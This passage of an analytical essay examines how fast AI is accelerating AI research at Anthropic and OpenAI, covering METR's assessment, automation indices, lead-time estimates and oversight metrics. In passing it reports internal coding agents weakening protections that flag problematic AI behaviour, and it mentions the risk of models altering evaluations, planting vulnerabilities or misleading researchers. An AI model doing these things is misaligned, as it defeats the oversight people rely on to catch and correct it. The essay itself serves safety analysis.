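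Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and they favour tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR accepts that it may therefore be overestimating the acceleration. It also suspects that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast by comparison. However, some growth rates have recently increased further, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

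AI progress can also accelerate just because people invent a new type of model, without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models date from 2024, and METR's earlier period already includes their first year, which limits how much of METR's result they can explain. But METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

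### Computing power

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, although AI companies have spent enormous sums on chips.

Growth in training compute can explain an acceleration in AI progress only if that growth itself speeds up. If compute triples every year, it contributes as much to progress this year as it did last year, so the rate of progress stays the same. For the rate to rise, compute would have to go, for instance, from tripling each year to growing nine-fold. METR, which had Anthropic's figures, found that training compute could not account for the acceleration.

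This answers the part of the objection about training. Anthropic could also have given its researchers more chips for experiments, which would speed up their work without automating any of it. METR's published reply doesn't address that possibility, but the full report may, since METR examined experiment compute when it looked for bottlenecks.

METR estimates that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and calls this figure substantially uncertain. This estimate is the hardest of the main findings to check. Outsiders can see that Anthropic's public models have improved quickly, but working out why requires data on staff, chips and algorithms that only the company has.

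### What staff said about their own productivity

In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

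Redwood Research had already doubted a much smaller number, Anthropic's earlier estimate of a fourfold productivity gain. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what that estimate would mean literally. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work, including thinking, writing and meetings, in each hour without any AI. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely.

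Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, derived a more moderate figure from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge each day. He argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a strong one.

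In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons backward from METR's finding that progress has doubled and asks how much faster researchers must be working to produce that result. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Her calculation has three steps.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute together. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to do all the accelerating, so they must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
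2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery with the same chips requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. After several months, she suggests, it may be about ten times what people could do without AI.

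Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because her second step is very sensitive to labour's share in producing research. If that share is *a*, making discovery *s* times as fast with the same chips requires *s*<sup>1/*a*</sup> times the labour.

| Labour's share | Labour needed to double discovery | Labour needed to triple it |
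|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |

Nobody knows the share well enough to choose between these rows, so almost any self-report between 3 and 40 would have seemed to fit.

The same model does show that a large gain in individual productivity produces a much smaller gain in overall progress. With equal shares throughout, Kwa's doubling of researchers' output would make algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2) and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. A fourfold gain in output would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast, and a twelvefold gain about 2.2 times. These figures all apply before the easy ideas run out. If Anthropic's employees overestimated their productivity by a factor of three, their reports would imply the 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card, not a doubling.

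### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

In early November, Anthropic told investors in its share offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already had. On her reading, the threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the best rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference. METR's central estimate is that the rate of progress doubled, and METR attributes most of the increase to AI.

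This reading is reasonable but open to dispute. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above 2. Anthropic's clause also refers to its best sustained rate. If its progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, as METR suspects, doubling the rate from those years is easier than doubling its best sustained rate.

Anthropic also requires progress to be twice as fast as it would expect without significant AI contributions. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI added 0.72, and the pace without it would have been 1.18. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast, short of the required 2. With the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to meet this condition. METR's interval includes 2.7, but its central estimate is well below that.

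The calculation may also partly reconcile Anthropic's public statement in August with METR's finding. A company whose progress has nearly doubled can truthfully say that AI has not doubled it if factors other than AI contributed. But readers of Anthropic's statement could hardly have been expected to notice this distinction.

Anthropic may still have met its threshold, because the company also counts it as met when it expects the doubling but hasn't yet observed it. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It wasn't confident, since its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Cotra goes further and argues that the acceleration could compound. She says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

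Zinner reports that later in November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its expectations for future models. This makes the dispute over 1.9 and 2 less important than it seemed, because the company only had to establish that progress was likely to double, not that it already had.

### Acceleration without replacement

AI still did not meet the clause about replacing Anthropic's researchers. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon. The researchers used AI mainly as an assistant.

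AI brought progress to double its old rate, or close to it, while people still directed the research, so one clause of the threshold was met, or nearly met, without the other. Cotra's picture of the labour gain shows how this can happen. She asks readers to imagine each researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. The researcher still makes every decision herself, but much sooner.

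This counts against the idea that a developer will learn about dangerous acceleration only when AI matches its best people, and against the third premise as an explanation of why the determination was so hard. Anthropic's researchers could judge the quality of AI's work well enough to tell that it was not yet making major contributions on its own. METR and Anthropic struggled with questions that a brilliant expert would find difficult even if the AI were mediocre, such as which earlier period to compare with, how much to trust a benchmark index and how much of the change to credit to AI.

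The case provides much less evidence about whether AI becomes dangerous at the same point that experts lose the ability to grade its work. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and experts could still grade the work. Neither change had clearly happened, so their order remained unknown.

### What outsiders could not check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the report's conclusions depended on it. METR's conclusions did depend on the missing material, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

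Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drove the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so he is one of the two people who decide whether the company has met its threshold. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

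His argument is good against publishing algorithms but weaker against showing the evidence to anyone else, since people can read a confidential document without passing it to competitors. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A second group of evaluators with the same access would also help, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and METR's team did not fully agree on them.

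For now the public has to trust METR's judgment, and METR was open about what might affect it. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. But it was willing to say that Anthropic had understated the acceleration just before a very large share offering, and this is some evidence that it wasn't too cautious.

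Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not reached a conclusion on that split. The omission doesn't affect the estimate of 1.9, but it matters for judging the danger, because a doubling of capability research is more worrying if safety research gets a shrinking share of computing power.

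Anthropic's final determination is hard for outsiders to check because it rests on what the company expects from future models. METR saw forecasts of a future model's results but was not free to publish them. Outsiders know that Anthropic expects to pass its threshold, but not by how much.

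## Whether partial automation gives an earlier warning

The fourth premise of the coincidence argument is that no earlier sign gives adequate warning. Partial automation is the most promising candidate for such a sign, because AI can do some research tasks, or most of the work under human direction, before it can replace the researchers. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how far partial automation had gone.

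A sign is useful to a developer if it meets four conditions:

1. People can measure it while experts can still grade the work.
2. It reliably comes before the danger.
3. It leaves enough lead time to prepare.
4. It triggers an action that the developer fixed in advance.

The last condition matters because a developer that waits for the sign to appear before discussing its response will lose lead time to the discussion. It will also have commercial reasons to conclude that the sign means little.

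Meeting all four at once is hard. Very early signs tend to predict poorly. For example, tools that complete lines of code appeared years before anyone needed to prepare for automated research. Later signs predict better but leave less time to prepare.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads". Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work by August. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that no task Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously.

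Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a weakness but probably doesn't invalidate them. It is easier to tell who did most of a task than how good the result is, so people could check a sample of the ratings even if they couldn't understand the research. However, the definition requires a person to approve the work but not to understand it, so the index could keep rising smoothly after approval had become a formality.

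The index gives early warning of the replacement of Anthropic's researchers, because Claude would have to lead nearly all the work before it could replace them. It is much worse at warning of acceleration. Four months after Anthropic's progress began to speed up, the index was still under 1%, though AI may not have been the main cause of the speedup at first. By the time METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, the latest published value was only 26%. A company that had planned to act when Claude led half of the work would have acted too late for Anthropic's own acceleration threshold.

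### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

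OpenAI published a second report on 18 November. In October, its agents completed 46% of tasks without human help when the tasks would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models.

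These differences make the overall rate hard to interpret. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If 20% of the tasks they are given are monitoring and 80% are coding, the overall rate is about 36%. If researchers switch to 60% monitoring and 40% coding, it rises to about 57%, even though the agents haven't improved at either kind of task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so its figures don't isolate changes in capability.

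The success rate could also understate improvement if researchers delegate harder work as models improve. In September OpenAI reported that researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks.

Another difficulty is who decides whether a task succeeded. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier and counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. This keeps the measurement reliable by leaving out the work that is hardest to grade. If OpenAI also published the share of tasks it left out, an increase in that share could be a warning that grading was starting to fail.

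According to the same report, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

People also supplied most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

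A shift from people to AI as the source of research ideas is probably more closely tied to the danger than any success rate, since choosing ideas is among the last parts of research that only people do well. But nobody has a good way to measure that shift. Researchers may not remember where an idea came from, and they have some reason to prefer that it was theirs.

### OpenAI's first High model

OpenAI has already applied an early threshold, its High level for self-improvement. In July, no model in the GPT-5.6 family reached it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI determined that Astra met the High threshold and Sol did not, according to the card as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra is the first model at this level that OpenAI has released outside the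 company.

OpenAI used five tests, in which models had to find out why past research experiments had failed, write faster programs for an OpenAI chip, cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an already trained model on a fixed budget, and compete on machine-learning problems with held-out data. People can score these tests without being better researchers than the model, because they know the right answer or can measure the result.

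In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae. This is almost exactly the comparison with a mid-career engineer that defines High. The poll was small and measured preferences, but researchers can answer such a question without recognising work beyond their own ability.

A High classification also triggers safeguards. Besides the security controls that the framework requires, OpenAI says it expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment during internal training and testing. It was concerned partly that a model could alter evaluation results, introduce vulnerabilities into research software or mislead researchers about experiments. This might look like ordinary work and cause harm later, when researchers relied on it to build another model. thezvi credits OpenAI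 with admitting that the model is High but doubts that the safeguards would be enough when it mattered most.

If OpenAI meets its target of March 2028, its models will have reached the High threshold about sixteen months before the company has an automated researcher. The threshold therefore meets the four conditions better than any other sign so far, and it is moderate evidence against the fourth premise. Nobody knows whether sixteen months is the right figure, or whether people will later wish OpenAI had acted differently at High. OpenAI's wording also leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached High earlier, in which case outsiders learned of it late.

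General measures of capability might not have shown that the threshold had been crossed. thezvi notes that Astra and Sol scored very close together on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, although other tests showed substantial differences between them.

### Why a rising share can mislead

It is tempting to read the share of research that AI does as a measure of how fast research is going. The relationship is far from proportional. Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of the work, measured by how long that work used to take people, and does it 100 times as fast. People do the rest at their old speed. The whole job then takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/100 of its former time, so the speed-up is

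1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/100)

This is a case of Amdahl's law, which describes how much a whole process speeds up when one part of it does. Anthropic called its code-review bottleneck a textbook example, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The formula covers only research labour, but AI progress also depends on chips for experiments and training. The last column of the table makes a simple adjustment for this, using the equal shares from Cotra's calculation and assuming that the supply of chips grows no faster than before. Under these assumptions, if labour speeds up by a factor of *L*, progress speeds up by a factor of (1 + √*L*)/2.

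| Share of work automated | Speed-up of research labour | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 9 times | 2 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 4 times |

Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed of labour. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% makes labour more than five times as fast, but on a chart of that share, the nine-point rise would look like a slowdown. Tracking the share of work that people still do would be better. Each time that share halves, labour becomes up to twice as fast, so a fall from 10% to 5% matters about as much as a fall from 100% to 50%.

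The assumed 100-fold speedup on automated tasks is too high, because people have to supervise the agents. If a task used to take a researcher ten hours and she now spends two hours directing and checking the agent, the task is five times as fast for her, however quickly the agent works. If 90% of the work speeds up that much and the rest doesn't change, labour as a whole becomes about 3.6 times as fast, rather than nine times. Supervision accounts for the difference, so a company under pressure to go faster will be tempted to cut supervision.

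Shares based on activity can be even more misleading. In mid-August OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday in its research organisation. By that count AI was already doing about three quarters of the work, which under the formula would make labour four times as fast. But an agent's hour isn't equivalent to a researcher's, and agents spend some of their time on tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do. OpenAI says overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures.

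A survey of OpenAI's staff implies a smaller gain. The company asked 101 of them what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, 60 people with agents would be worth 100 without them, so agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. In the formula, that corresponds to automating about 40% of the work. The true gain could be larger, because people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues even hypothetically.

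The best check is whether models are improving faster. OpenAI's use of agents per researcher rose 11-fold between May and October. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of Epoch's index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only about 17% faster. Most of this period came before the rise in agent use, so the comparison doesn't show that agents are ineffective, but it does show that agent use can rise sharply before progress visibly changes, or without any visible change.

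A developer that treated the share of work AI leads as the *p* in the formula would make the opposite mistake and underestimate the acceleration. With Claude leading 26% of Anthropic's work, the table gives an increase in progress of about a tenth, whereas METR found that progress had roughly doubled. The simple model could be wrong about how much chips hold research back. But Claude also collaborated on most of the work it didn't lead, and probably made that work faster too, so the share it led is not *p*.

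### How much time a warning gives

Time horizons allow a rough calculation of lead time. Suppose a developer treats a 50% horizon of 40 hours (one working week) as its warning, and the danger begins at 520 hours (thirteen working weeks). The horizon must grow 13-fold, which takes about 3.7 doublings (log<sub>2</sub> 13).

| Time per doubling | Lead time |
|---|---|
| 89 days, METR's January estimate for models since 2024 | About 11 months |
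| Four months, the best-supported recent rate | About 15 months |
| Seven months, roughly the rate since 2019 | About 26 months |

The 520-hour figure is only an example. If the danger began at 160 hours, about a month of work, there would be two doublings and a lead time of six, eight or fourteen months. Progress could also speed up after the warning. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before, the 15-month lead time shrinks to about 13 months.

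Measurement error is a bigger problem. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, under its usual scoring rule, ran from 5 to 40 hours. That range covers three doublings, which take a year at the recent rate and would use up most of the lead time in this example. METR's tests were also unreliable above 16 hours, so a developer relying on them in mid-2026 could not have told when a model reached 40 hours.

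Whether eleven or fifteen months is enough depends on the safeguard, and some take only weeks. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It also shut down the service it used to run code during training and brought it back with heavy restrictions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI took nearly two months to release a replacement with stronger safeguards after it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access.

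Safeguards built quickly can have gaps. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said on 20 October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened protections meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A developer needs time both to build safeguards and to find such failures.

Laws and institutions take longer. Chan and colleagues point out that it already takes years to understand the effects of a new technology and develop a response. Of the three lead times in the table, only 26 months could plausibly be long enough, and it is based on a rate of progress that has since been exceeded. To respond to a 40-hour warning, a government would probably need to pass a law beforehand that takes effect when the warning comes.

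Nobody knows how long some safeguards will take to build. OpenAI says that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems. If that requires a scientific breakthrough, no fixed lead time guarantees that the breakthrough will come, and the useful response to a warning is to slow down until it does. Whether a warning is adequate therefore depends partly on whether the developer is willing to stop.

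### Watching oversight instead of ability

A developer can also look for signs that people are losing track of the research. Chan and colleagues break the oversight gap into parts that a developer can track. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs, which depends on the amount of work, the number of errors in it and the stakes. Oversight capacity includes the expertise, staff time and tools available. A developer can achieve less oversight than its capacity allows, for example because it wants to save money or because its staff are careless.

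Suppose a company's research needs 1,000 hours of careful review a week and gets 800. AI then doubles the amount of research, so the review needed rises to 2,000 hours. If new tools let the staff do the equivalent of 1,400 hours, the company could truthfully announce that it was doing 75% more review than before, even though the shortfall had grown from 200 hours a week to 600.

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics of automation, progress and oversight. Some of the easiest for companies to start with are how often they use AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time and what AI systems are permitted to do. Recording incidents in which AI systems subvert the research takes somewhat more work. Establishing how much review each past defect had received takes the most, because someone has to investigate every case.

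These metrics are probably more useful than tests of research ability for assessing the danger that AI systems might tamper with their successors. A company can also count permissions and hours of review without grading any research. The metrics based on incidents and defects come later, since they record failures that have already happened, but they can still give warning if the early failures are minor.

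Chan and colleagues advise combining metrics because none tracks automation or its effects perfectly. For instance, if AI takes on more high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone. They also recommend comparing progress in safety research with progress in capability research.

OpenAI has published something close to such a comparison. Its documented work on safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI attributed this to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. The added effort is encouraging, but safety research could still be falling behind capability research, because AI assistance may add more to each hour of capability work.

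Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody has said what value of metrics like these would mean too much risk, so the metrics can't be used to decide when to act. They propose comprehension audits instead, because a failed audit would automatically stop the affected work. The objection is fair, but it is about how companies use the metrics, and companies could commit to specific actions at specific values.

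### The dispute over lower thresholds

Anthropic's policy mentions earlier thresholds with milder safeguards. The case for them is that less burdensome precautions require less certainty. For example, a company could commit to an outside review of its oversight once people do less than half of the research. If the review proved premature, the company would have wasted some staff time. If the company waited for proof that AI could replace its staff, it would need stronger precautions at once and have less time to arrange them.

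Lower thresholds also avoid much of the problem of expert judgment, because experts apply them to work they understand. OpenAI could tell which of its two November models met the High threshold, but it may be far harder to tell whether a later agent is a superhuman scientist.

Critics can object that early warnings may be false alarms. If a company had decided in 2024 that success on RE-Bench would mean AI could do its researchers' jobs, Claude Opus 4.6 would have triggered the warning, and Anthropic's own assessment implies that the warning would have been false. After a few false alarms, people may start to ignore the warnings. A company may also drop a threshold that becomes inconvenient. Anthropic removed its entry-level threshold just as models approached it, though the policy that replaced it may well be better.

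Companies can also game a warning sign once it has consequences for them. If crossing 50% on Anthropic's index brought burdensome restrictions, a team could split each project into small requests so that a person appeared to lead work that Claude was doing. The company's own models would then rate the result. Outside evaluators could check a sample, but companies might need to report some figures confidentially. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up systems for confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. This would protect commercial secrets better than open publication, but the public would depend on officials to notice a warning and act on it.

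Researchers doubt that anyone can draw a good line. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk from AI, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Many of the doubts concerned red lines, meaning limits that developers should not cross. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion.

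This is a serious objection to any single number that would halt development. A horizon of 334 hours or a share of 90% is precise, but a system could cross either threshold without being dangerous, or become dangerous before crossing it. The objection is less serious for an early warning that leads to mild precautions. Such a warning doesn't have to capture the whole risk, as long as it comes before the risk often enough to justify the false alarms. Several imperfect signs together can do this better than one.

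The larger weakness at present is that most early signs don commit companies to any action. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed values of its published automation metrics that would trigger limits. OpenAI's High level is an exception, but it is a separate threshold, and a further rise in agents' success rates would not commit the company to anything. Earlier signs are therefore more available than the fourth premise suggests, but the premise is closer to the truth about whether companies have arranged to use them.

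Some proposals would slow the loop directly. Bodkin and colleagues cite one that would cap the computing power companies use for capability research and make them wait before using a new model for AI research. The delay would add to the lead time because companies could not immediately use each model to help build the next.

When OpenAI restricted experiments with Astra in August because of the model's possible cyber abilities, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in a week. But researchers shifted chips to work on other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. Although the restriction moved Astra into a more secure environment, it would have done little to slow AI research as a whole. A company that wants to use an early warning to gain time would therefore have to limit total research computing power, not just the use of the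 model that triggered the warning.
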